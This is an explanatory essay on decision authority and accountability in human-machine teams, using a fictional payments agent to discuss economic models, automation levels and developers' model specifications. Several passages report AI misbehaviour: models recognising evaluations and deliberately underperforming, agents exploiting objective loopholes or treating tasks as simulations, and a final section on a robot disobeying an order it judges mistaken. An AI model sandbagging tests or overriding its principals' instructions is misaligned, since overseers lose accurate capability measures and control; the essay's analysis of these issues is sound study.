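# Authority and accountability in human-machine teams

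## What do authority and accountability mean in a human-machine team?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to do a shared task. A pilot and an autopilot form one, as do a warehouse worker and the software that directs her from shelf to shelf. In another, a company uses an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as changing files or sending payments, rather than only returning text) to prepare its payments to suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, notes any discrepancy and recommends that the company pay, reject or hold. It cannot release the money, so a manager does that by approving the day's recommendations in a batch. One afternoon the agent mixes up two suppliers with similar names, the manager approves the batch, and £40,000 goes to the wrong company.

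We can ask who decided to make that payment, who could have stopped it, and who has to explain it now. The manager signed, so on paper she decided. But the summary she saw showed a clean match, and people in another department set how similar two names must be to count as a match. The company's auditor will still question the manager.

The case is fictional, but firms run teams much like it. Microsoft, which supplies software to the bank BNY and gives a favourable account of its work, describes an agent there that reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, works out which country's "York" it means, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. BNY has nearly 140 of these "digital employees", each with a login, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns tasks and checks output.

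Questions about who decides and who answers for decisions are much older than AI, but they have become pressing because agents now act as well as advise. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points to agents in live use that delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and some firms already list agents on their organisation charts. Management has not kept up. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 37% of whom said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions in their organisation was inconsistent or unclear.

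### Authority on paper and in practice

Decision authority is the right to choose what the team does, including the right to overrule another member. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) separates the rights to propose, recommend, execute, approve and stop, so having one does not imply having the others. The paper is about research teams, but the same distinction applies in an office, where the payments agent may recommend but not execute. Letting it execute would be a larger change than it looks, because permission to act directly can alter the speed and reversibility of the consequences and removes a chance to review them first (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Authority also differs from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, defines authority as which decisions an agent may make and autonomy as how independently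 it makes them. An agent with permission to schedule payments might check with a clerk every time, or never.

The manager's signature raises a harder problem, which economists studied long before AI agents existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what the organisation decides. Their model has a superior and a subordinate, both human, who must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he knows, he recommends *his* favourite, and she approves it, since choosing blindly could turn out worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between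 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigating. The middle term is where the subordinate has real authority: with probability (1 − *E*)*e* his proposal goes through under her signature. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the payments manager looks properly into one payment in ten and the agent produces a firm recommendation for nine in ten. The agent's recommendation then settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 payments in a hundred, though the manager signs all of them.

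In the model, the manager checks up to the point where (1 − α*e*)*B* equals the cost of a little more checking. The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy, so a good subordinate gets less supervision. A manager who skims the paperwork after a year of clean payments may be behaving sensibly, but she has still lost control of the payment that is wrong. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency also reduce checking, and a manager signing a batch of payments at the end of the day faces both.

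Part of the theory does not carry over easily to software. Aghion and Tirole thought some overload was good for an organisation, because a subordinate who expects less interference puts more effort into finding good projects. The subordinate makes that effort because he has a private stake in the outcome, such as his career. The payments agent has no career, so this benefit seems to disappear, leaving only the loss of control. The part about information still applies, since it requires only that one party knows more than the other. A company also cannot assume that an agent's interests match its own just because the agent has no career. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that designers may give a system an imperfect objective, or that the system may exploit loopholes in it. An agent tuned to clear invoices quickly might accept doubtful matches too readily.

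The people who set the agent up can also hold real authority. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the £40,000 decision, the manager held formal authority, but much of the real authority lay in the agent's recommendation and with the people who wrote the matching rule behind it.

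The manager had the right to override, which means replacing another member's decision with one's own before it takes effect, but that right may not have been enough for her to stop the payment. Zheng and colleagues count an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and actually refuse or escalate. They add that explanations and confidence scores do not guarantee this, because such information has not reliably improved how people and AI perform together. Aghion and Tirole describe a less demanding remedy in a footnote: a superior who cannot tell which project is best can still withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules out the worst one. Without understanding how the agent matches invoices, the manager could refuse any payment whose paperwork does not show the supplier's registered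 bank account beside the account about to receive the money.

Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to act and a duty to report. Tomašev and colleagues stress that splitting a job into sub-tasks counts as delegation only if someone also assigns authority and responsibility. They want stricter limits on tasks whose results nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, than on tasks that produce a draft. Aghion and Tirole describe a halfway arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without asking and the superior may check afterwards and stop the project. Stopping has a cost, so she does it only when letting the project continue would cost more. A company might let its agent pay invoices under £500 on those terms, but they would be a poor fit for a £40,000 transfer to a stranger, because getting the money back could cost nearly that much.

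### Responsibility and accountability

People easily confuse two meanings of "responsibility": having a duty to make sure something is done properly, and deserving praise or blame for how it turned out. The manager had that duty before the payment went out, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known and what she could have done about it in the time she had.

Accountability is narrower. It means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, and the consequences can be a fine or simply the damage to a career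 from having to explain oneself in public. Bovens held that the *possibility* of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. For the same reason, he denied that transparency is enough. Open records help a forum, but nobody in particular has to read them or question anyone about them.

The payments agent can supply some of what Bovens asks for. It can log every match and generate an answer when the auditor asks why it chose that supplier. It is harder to make the agent face consequences. "It can't be hired or fired," Matthew Kropp of the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, told Fortune (2026), and so a person has to be responsible for the process. A firm can switch an agent off, and BNY plans a formal "offboarding" for digital employees when better versions arrive. That may prevent the next error, but it leaves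 the auditor with nobody to question about this one. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which Kropp co-wrote, uses the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between whoever people think is responsible and whoever an organisation can hold responsible.

The word "autonomous" widens that distance. Medsker and Virmani observe that engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers in the tradition of Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Explaining the lost £40,000 by saying that the agent acted autonomously shifts from the engineers' meaning to the philosophers' and draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's permissions and deployed it. Medsker and Virmani argue that such human choices always lie behind what looks like a machine's decision. They seem right about how these decisions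 come about, but that does not show that any one of those people could have foreseen the error. This difficulty underlies what philosophers call the responsibility gap.

### When ability, authority, control and responsibility do not match

If the manager protests, she will probably say that she is taking the blame for something she had little power over. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who studied how drivers and highly automated cars can share control, built a design rule around that kind of complaint in 2012. The rule uses four terms. Ability is having the skill and the means to do something, including enough time. Authority is what an actor may do. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility includes both the duty that someone assigns beforehand and the blame or credit that follows. Nobody in the team should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than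 authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Those who had more control should carry more of the responsibility. Where a machine had control, that share of the responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it.

| Mismatch | Example from the payments office |
|---|---|
| Responsibility without control | The manager takes the blame for a payment that the agent released overnight. |
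| Responsibility without authority | A clerk must prevent duplicate payments but has no right to hold one. |
| Authority without ability | The manager may reject any payment but has four seconds for each. |
| Ability without authority | The agent detects a forged invoice but has no permission to hold the payment. |
| Control without authority | The agent releases money with a leftover password, against company rules. |
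| Control without responsibility | A contractor writes the matching rule, and nobody asks him about the error. |

The inequality allows ability without authority, and a company may well want a new agent to start that way. The other mismatches violate the inequality, and some can appear without anyone changing a permission. If the number of invoices rises from twenty a day to four hundred, the manager still has the same authority but is much less able to use it.

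Flemisch and colleagues knowingly broke the rule in a European project on automated driving. Their design let the car take over in an emergency that came too fast for the driver to handle. The driver could still override the car, although he could not do better at that moment. They accepted the mismatch because liability law and regulation required that a driver always be able to override. The rule is also hard to apply precisely. A court may divide blame into percentages after an accident, but they conceded that beforehand people describe responsibility in words, often vague ones. The rule is probably most useful for catching gross mismatches early, while designers are still deciding who may do what. They must also decide who may change the arrangement later. In the payments office, someone has the right to raise the agent's spending limit from nothing to £500, and that right may matter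 more than any single signature.

### Supervisor and subordinate, or partners

In the supervisor-subordinate model, one party does the work and the other sets tasks, checks the results and can overrule. The payments team follows this model with the machine as subordinate. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary for business leaders, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves decisions, from a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. The payments manager is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the agent paid suppliers by itself while she watched a dashboard. The machine may also be the supervisor. Tomašev and colleagues note that ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to allocate tasks to workers and set their performance targets. Researchers call this algorithmic management. A finance department could do the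 same with software that hands invoices to clerks, times their work and returns any it scores as faulty.

In the partnership model, person and machine both take initiative, adjust to each other and share decisions. For example, an accountant and an AI agent might review disputed invoices together. The agent flags an unfamiliar bank account, the accountant remembers that the supplier changed banks in the spring, and either can put the payment on hold. RAND's commentary favours treating AI as an active partner, but also calls for every system to have a documented human owner, "not a committee", who is accountable for its failures. A company can do both, since partners can share decisions even if only one of them answers to the auditor. The human partner is then accountable for some of the machine's choices, and whether that is fair depends on how much real authority she had over them.

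## How do the supervisor-subordinate and partnership models work?

Engineers developed the supervisor-subordinate model for machines that worked at a distance. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a study of remotely operated underwater robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do such demanding work unaided. They instead proposed supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them.

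Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five steps, most fully in his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, instructs it in terms it can carry out, monitors its progress, intervenes when it finishes or goes wrong, and learns from the result. In the payments office, the manager might plan for the agent to handle domestic invoices and leave foreign ones to a clerk. She instructs the agent by setting the matching rule and the list of approved suppliers, monitors it by reading the day's recommendations, and intervenes by refusing one. If she learns that the agent has mixed up two suppliers, she should either improve the rule or change the plan so that a clerk handles suppliers with similar names.

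The payments office, however, has split these steps between people. Another department wrote the matching rule, and the manager only monitors and intervenes. She can reject a wrong payment on Monday and see the same mistake on Tuesday, because nobody is responsible for passing the lesson on to the department that wrote the rule.

### Ten levels of automation

A supervisor also has to decide how much the machine may do without approval. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten options. Most people know the list from a shorter version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column of the table below applies that version to the payments office.

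| Level | What the computer does | In the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | A clerk reads and pays every invoice |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Software lists every account that might match |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Software shows the three likeliest accounts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends one account and one action |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The money goes when the manager approves |
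| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | The money goes at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent pays and sends her a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if she asks | The agent pays and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The agent reports only payments it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent pays, and nobody can intervene |

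The agent by itself is at level 4 because it recommends one action and has no permission to carry it out. The whole arrangement is at level 5 because the manager's approval releases the money without any further action.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the manager does nothing: the payment waits for her at level 5 but goes out at level 6. Suppose 400 invoices arrive and she has time to examine 100 before the bank's deadline. At level 5, if she approves only those, 300 suppliers wait for their money. At level 6, the other 300 payments go out unexamined. Which is worse depends on whether a late payment costs more than a wrong one, and the answer for a £60 stationery bill may not hold for a £40,000 transfer. Batch approval blurs the difference between the levels, because a manager who examines 100 payments and approves all 400 with one click sends out 300 unexamined, as at level 6,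 while the records show that she approved every payment, as level 5 requires.

In the fuller version of the scale, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues point out that this veto also assumes she is following the machine's work as it happens and has some means of stopping it, which the original diagram left out.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The payments agent collects all the invoices and does all the matching, so automation is high at the first two stages. At the third, the agent recommends and the manager chooses. At the fourth, software sends the money once she has approved. The £40,000 error arose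 during analysis, but the company had put its human check at the third stage.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a proper scale. A computer that filters a list of options the person cannot check may hold the real authority, even though listing options seems a smaller power than choosing between them. They also distinguish two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (doing the work without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine at level 6 may do every part of a task by itself but start only when a person tells it to, so one could call it fully autonomous, half autonomous or not autonomous at all. Sheridan and Verplank had meant their levels for a single step in a decision, but researchers later applied them to whole teams. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The levels can still be used to settle the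 narrow question of what happens to a particular payment if nobody responds.

### How AI developers write subordination into their models

A company that buys an AI agent inherits some of these choices, because the maker of the underlying model has already trained it to rank the people who might give it orders. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a software firm built the payments agent on an OpenAI model, the firm is the developer and the manager is a user.

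OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and calls the ranking the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. At the top are hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb. Most of the other rules are defaults. For example, the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, although a lower-level default discourages abuse. Users can set aside user-level principles by saying so, while context alone can override the weakest defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

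Suppose the software firm, as developer, has told the agent never to arrange a payment above £10,000 without a second signature, and the manager tells it to arrange £40,000 now. The firm's instruction should prevail. The agent also may not hand the job to another agent that has no such limit, because under the October version models must not get round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

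The model has less power to resist a user who is making a mistake but breaking no rule. OpenAI wants it to point out consequences she may have overlooked, such as the regret that could follow an angry email, and then leave the decision to her. It should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. If the manager insists on an unusual but permitted payment, the agent should raise its doubts once and then do as she asks. It must also support people who try to correct it or shut it down, and it should report its disagreements openly.

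These rules matter more as models act in situations that nobody described to them in advance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives this as the reason for the revision, saying that models need the judgement to go beyond specific instructions while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. These aims can conflict. For example, an agent might judge that it is in a test and overwrite a supplier's bank details. OpenAI wants to prevent this kind of judgement, so a root-level instruction, which users cannot override, requires the model to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation. Yet the October revision also moved the broader principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

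Anthropic ranks those who instruct its Claude models in a similar order, but it relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the OpenAI document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, Claude trusts Anthropic most, then operators (the companies that build products on Claude), then users. The order is not strict, since an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Claude should follow an operator's reasonable instructions without demanding an explanation, much as an employee would for a fairly trusted employer. It may decline a task that it judges sufficiently unethical, even one from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not back up its refusal with deception or sabotage, or by resisting shutdown.

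*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers ought to build ethical limits into AI subordinates. People expect something similar from human subordinates, who should refuse illegal orders and answer for what they do. The paper adds that the limits on AI typically bind end users but not the designers, who can change them, and that users can often get round them too. Organisations should therefore not rely only on a model's refusals to protect against a bad order.

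A published ranking also leaves some disputes open. The manager and her clerk are both users, so ranking developers above users does not settle whose instruction takes priority if the manager and clerk disagree about an invoice. The software firm or the company has to write that rule. Developers in several parts of the world now publish documents of this kind, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

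### Partnership

In a partnership, the machine can also ask the person for help. Terrence Fong developed a version of this, called collaborative control, in his 2001 doctoral thesis on remotely driven robot vehicles. A robot under ordinary remote control stops when it cannot interpret what is in front of it. Fong's robot could send its operator a picture of the obstacle and ask whether it was safe to drive through. The operator still set the goals, but the robot treated her as a source of advice who might be slow, mistaken or absent, and it had some freedom in how to use her answers.

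Under this approach, a payments agent that met an unfamiliar bank account would ask the accountant whether the supplier had changed banks, and hold the payment if she did not reply. Her answer would give the agent information it lacks. But answering takes time, and an agent that asked about every invoice would save her none.

Gary Klein and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), derived a longer list of requirements from the way people work together. Members of a human team agree, usually tacitly, to pursue a shared goal and to warn the others if they can no longer do their part. They are predictable enough for others to plan around, they let others redirect them, and they keep repairing their shared understanding of the situation. Klein and colleagues wanted machines to do all of this, and also to show their state and intentions, read their partners'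 signals, help negotiate goals and direct attention, and limit the effort spent on coordination. Few office systems come close to meeting these requirements. A payments agent breaks the basic agreement if it loses its connection to the supplier records overnight and goes on issuing recommendations in the same confident format.

Johnson and colleagues built a design method, coactive design, on this work. It starts from how team members depend on each other, whereas the ten-level scale starts from how independent the machine is. Dependence is hard when one member cannot act until another has done something, as when a payment cannot go out until the manager approves it. With soft dependence, a member can act without the other's help but does better with it. The agent can process an invoice without hearing that the supplier changed banks in the spring, for example, but knowing this would improve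 its work. Johnson and colleagues suggest from their own observation that support for soft dependence separates great teams from good ones, though they give no measurements.

A designer using the method lists what the person and the computer need from each other at each step of a task. According to Johnson and colleagues, a person approving an action needs to know, among other things, the reasoning behind the computer's choice and how confident the computer is in it. The computer needs her approval and any constraints she wants to impose. The same exercise in the payments office might have prompted someone to ask what evidence supported the words "clean match".

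In a 2014 paper, Johnson and colleagues reduced the needs of such a team to three requirements. Each party must be observable, predictable and directable by the other. When an accountant and an agent review disputed invoices together, for example, observability means that she can see which records the agent has checked and the agent gets some signal that she has read its warning. Predictability means that she can rely on the agent to hold any payment to a new account, and it can rely on her to clear the holds before the bank closes. Directability means that she can send the agent back to check again, and its hold can make her look at an invoice she would have approved.

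This does not make the accountant and the software equals. For example, the company might let either of them place a hold but let only the accountant lift one. Observability also has a drawback for her, because the software can respond to what she has read only if it records what she reads, and her employer could use the same records to time her work.

### Can a machine be a teammate?

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a teammate. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots don't meet the requirements for successful members identified by research on human teams. Robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may come to distrust them and reject them from the team. Groom and Nass recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist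 Ben Shneiderman worries that designers who set out to build a teammate may imitate human abilities and obscure human responsibility, when they could be building powerful tools that people control.

Thomas O'Neill and colleagues set a different test in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), a review of experiments. By their test, a machine can be a team member without a sense of self if it has a distinct role, substantial autonomy, and work that depends on that of its human colleagues in pursuit of a common goal.

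Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. The agent that reviews disputed invoices could meet the standard of O'Neill and colleagues and fail that of Groom and Nass, even if everyone agreed on the facts about the agent. Shneiderman's worry, however, is about how people behave once they adopt the word, which experiments on calling an agent an "employee" can test. Developers have also changed their vocabulary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool", and the 2026 version refers to the model as GPT instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The new name gave the model no additional authority, because the chain of command stayed the same.

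Earp and colleagues, a large group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and AI researchers, ask which expectations between coworkers still make sense when one of them is a machine. This may be a more productive question. They assume, for the sake of argument, that current AI systems have no welfare of their own. If so, the norm of returning favours mostly no longer applies, because the accountant cannot benefit the agent by covering for it on a busy day. The exchange may also become less fair to her. They cite experiments on creative work in which people received less credit for what they made with AI than for what they made alone, but remained fully responsible when it turned out badly. The agent's provider may also gain data as well as fees from her work.

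The norms of hierarchy apply in part to an AI subordinate. It can do tasks competently, without tiring or complaining, and defer to its superior, but it cannot take moral responsibility for obeying.

An AI superior raises a more basic difficulty, because it may lack the authority to give orders. Earp and colleagues suggest that if genuine authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, a machine that gives orders is like a small child bossing her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. They leave open whether authority does require that capacity, but they expect people to defer anyway to a system that is consistently good at its job. Pupils may come to feel that they ought to hand in their homework because a capable AI teacher told them to, whether or not anyone has given it the right to command. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a system would acquire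 real authority while its formal authority remained in doubt.

### What researchers count as a team

Experiments on "human-AI teams" cover very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 studies from 53 papers, using categories that psychologists had devised for human teams. The categories covered how the members' tasks depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led, and how information flowed. Five combinations of these features occurred at least three times.

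| Type of team | Studies | How the members work |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI makes a recommendation, then one person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely and share leadership |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI, and neither can finish the job alone |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share leadership |
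| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share leadership |

The payments manager and her agent are a clear example of the AI assistant type. Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI in such a pair is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task herself and always makes the final decision. If researchers required that a machine teammate have unique abilities and that people regard it as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies (46%) would be excluded, including all the studies of AI assistants and of the two types in which person and machine do the same job.

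This makes it risky to apply findings from one team to another. A lesson about sharing the lead with an AI in the car-football game *Rocket League* may be of little use to a payments manager who does not share the lead. The disputed-invoice partnership, in which an accountant and an agent have different roles, go back and forth and share the initiative, is even rarer. Only two studies in Hughes and Habli's data fit that description, one a simulated rescue and the other an exercise in designing a fitness app. AI systems managed others in only two studies as well, while people did so in 20. AI systems gave advice in 32. Only one of the two researchers did the coding, and the search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it will have missed work under other names, such as human-autonomy teaming. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to suggest that experiments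 provide much more evidence about machines as advisers than about machines as partners or bosses.

Hughes and Habli classify teams by how the experimenters set them up, but in a working office the arrangement can change without anyone redesigning it. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, offers terms that help people notice such changes. For each decision, he asks who frames the problem, who can redirect the work and who answers for the result. His spectrum runs from people deciding without AI to AI deciding without people. In between, a "centaur" is a team in which a person leads and AI contributes, and a "minotaur" is one in which AI drives the work while people supervise, handle exceptions or sign. A "co-equal" team lies between those two, and each side must be able to change the direction of the work, for instance by changing what counts as evidence.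 A team does not qualify as co-equal if the AI only influences a person who keeps control of the direction.

The payments office is formally a centaur, but it is closer to a minotaur in practice because the agent's recommendations settle most payments. Jadad expects this drift to be common, because systems improve and people challenge them less while the titles and signatures stay the same. His framework is conceptual, and he has no data on how often the drift happens. He also allows that the arrangements might perform equally well on tasks of similar stakes and difficulty.

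## Who should have the final say, the person or the machine?

Suppose the payments agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 40 of them wrong. The company gives the final say to a reviewer who catches 60% of the agent's errors but also overturns 3% of its correct recommendations. She removes 24 errors and adds, on average, 28.8 new ones (3% of 960), so the total rises from 40 to 44.8. If all errors were equally bad, the company would do better to let the agent decide alone.

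Missed errors and wrong overrides are rarely equally bad. A missed error may send money to a stranger, while a wrong override usually just makes a supplier wait. If a wrong override does one unit of harm and a missed error does ten, the agent's 40 errors do 400 units of harm without a reviewer. With the reviewer, the 16 errors she misses do 160 units and her wrong overrides do 28.8, for a total of 188.8. She reduces the harm by more than half, even though she adds more errors than she removes.

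In general, giving her the final say reduces the cost when

*pdC* > (1 − *p*)*fc*,

where *p* is the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that she catches, *f* the share of its correct outputs that she overturns, *C* the cost of a missed error and *c* the cost of a wrong override. With the figures above, the review pays as soon as a missed error costs more than 1.2 times as much as a wrong override, ignoring her salary. The answer can change even if she doesn't. If a better agent makes 4 errors in 1,000, she catches 2.4 of them but overturns about 30 correct recommendations, and the cost rises from 40 to 45.9 even at ten to one.

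The effect of an override also matters. If the reviewer may only hold a payment and ask for more evidence, a wrong intervention delays the payment by a day. A driver has no similarly low-risk way to override a car's emergency braking, because a wrong override may be as deadly as a missed error. The company could also send the reviewer only some of the invoices, such as those she is more likely than the agent to get right.

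### How the final say affects effort

The calculation treats the reviewer's 60% as fixed, but how hard she looks may depend on whether her view counts. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this by adding an AI to Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority. A company must choose a project, and both an employee and an AI can investigate. The employee's favourite is worth *b* to her and α*B* to the company. The company's favourite is worth *B* to the company and β*b* to her. Like α in the original model, β is at most 1 and rises as their interests converge. A third project would hurt them both, and a neutral option, such as doing nothing, is worth zero. At first nobody knows which project is which.

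The company begins by giving the final say to either the employee or the AI. The employee then decides how much effort to make. At a cost of *g*(*e*), she learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*. The AI learns it with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and can then identify the company's favourite. Whoever lacks the final say reports what they found, in a form the other can verify, and the one with the final say chooses. If neither has learned anything, they take the neutral option. The company can expect

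*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the employee decides, and

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if the AI decides.

Who has the final say matters only when both the employee and the AI have found the answer, since she then picks her favourite and the AI picks the company's. For a given amount of effort, the company would therefore never lose by letting the AI decide. But the employee's effort also depends on who decides. A little more effort is worth (1 − β*E*)*b* to her if she has the final say, but only (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI has it, because her findings then count only when the AI has found nothing. If the AI decides, she may therefore be tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it.

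The table below shows the formulas' results for the made-up values *B* = 100, *b* = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, with an effort cost of *e*²/2. The employee's favourite is nearly as good for the company as the company's own favourite, but the company's favourite gives the employee only half as much as her own.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer (*E*) | Her effort if she decides | Company's payoff | Her effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff |
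|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 83.0 | 0.80 | 77.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 80.0 | 0.50 | 72.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 86.0 | 0.20 | 83.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 92.4 | 0.05 | 95.2 |

When the AI improves from 0.2 to 0.5, the company is worse off no matter who has the final say, because the AI's extra findings do not make up for the employee's reduced effort. In this example, the company does best without AI until *E* reaches about 0.89. If it has to use AI, it should leave the final say with the employee until *E* passes 0.875.

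This happens because the employee would investigate everything without an AI but eases off quickly once she has one. A better AI would always be worth having if her effort barely responded to it, or if her interests were far from the company's. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should always decide when *E* is at least as large as α. With α at 0.4 and *E* at 0.5, for example, the company gets 60 if the AI decides and 42.5 if the employee does.

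Athey and colleagues also find that a company may prefer a biased AI. If the AI sometimes proposes projects that the employee especially dislikes, she has more reason to find a good one herself. They call this kind of AI "antagonistic". They call an AI "unreliable" if it has the final say but is deliberately made less capable than it could be. Both seem like drastic ways to get employees to put in more effort. A company could instead pay people for careful checking or redesign their jobs, but Athey and colleagues set these options aside to study authority alone.

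Current AI agents differ from the AI in the basic version of this model, which either finds the right answer or reports nothing. If that AI handled 1,000 invoices with *E* at 0.96, it would leave 40 blank, and the employee would know which ones needed attention. The payments agent gives 1,000 recommendations in the same format, and 40 of them are wrong. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are mistaken, which makes the errors harder to find.

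The model also assumes that everyone knows how capable the AI is. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading AI models, in controlled settings, recognised evaluations and deliberately underperformed on some of them. A company that measures *E* in a trial may therefore get a figure that does not hold in daily use. The assumption that the employee can verify the AI's report is more realistic for documents than for explanations. She can compare an invoice with a bank record, but an AI's written reasoning does not always match how it produced its answer. The manager in the payments office has a neutral option, which is to hold the invoice, but a car at motorway speed may not have one.

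The employee's motive may also differ. In the model, she investigates because she prefers some projects to others, as a lorry driver might prefer a route through a friend's town. The payments manager probably doesn't care which supplier gets paid, and checks mainly to avoid blame for a mistake. Having the final say might still make her check more, because she would then be responsible for any mistake. The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect people to check less when a machine decides, but doesn't estimate how much less.

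### When a machine should depart from orders

Even if a person gives all the orders, the machine may not always carry them out. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when a person would be better off with a machine that sometimes disobeys. They use "robot" to mean any autonomous system, and suggest that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

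In this model, the person and the robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Every action has several features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. The robot knows the features but has to infer the weights from her orders. She usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of each order is proportional to exp(value/noise), so she nearly always picks the best action when the noise is very low and picks nearly at random when it is very high.

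Suppose a manager's orders to a payment agent have consistently favoured early-payment discounts over avoiding small late fees. She then orders the agent to give up a £900 discount to avoid a £5 fee. An obedient agent would comply, but the kind Milli and colleagues describe would treat the order as a probable mistake and take the discount.

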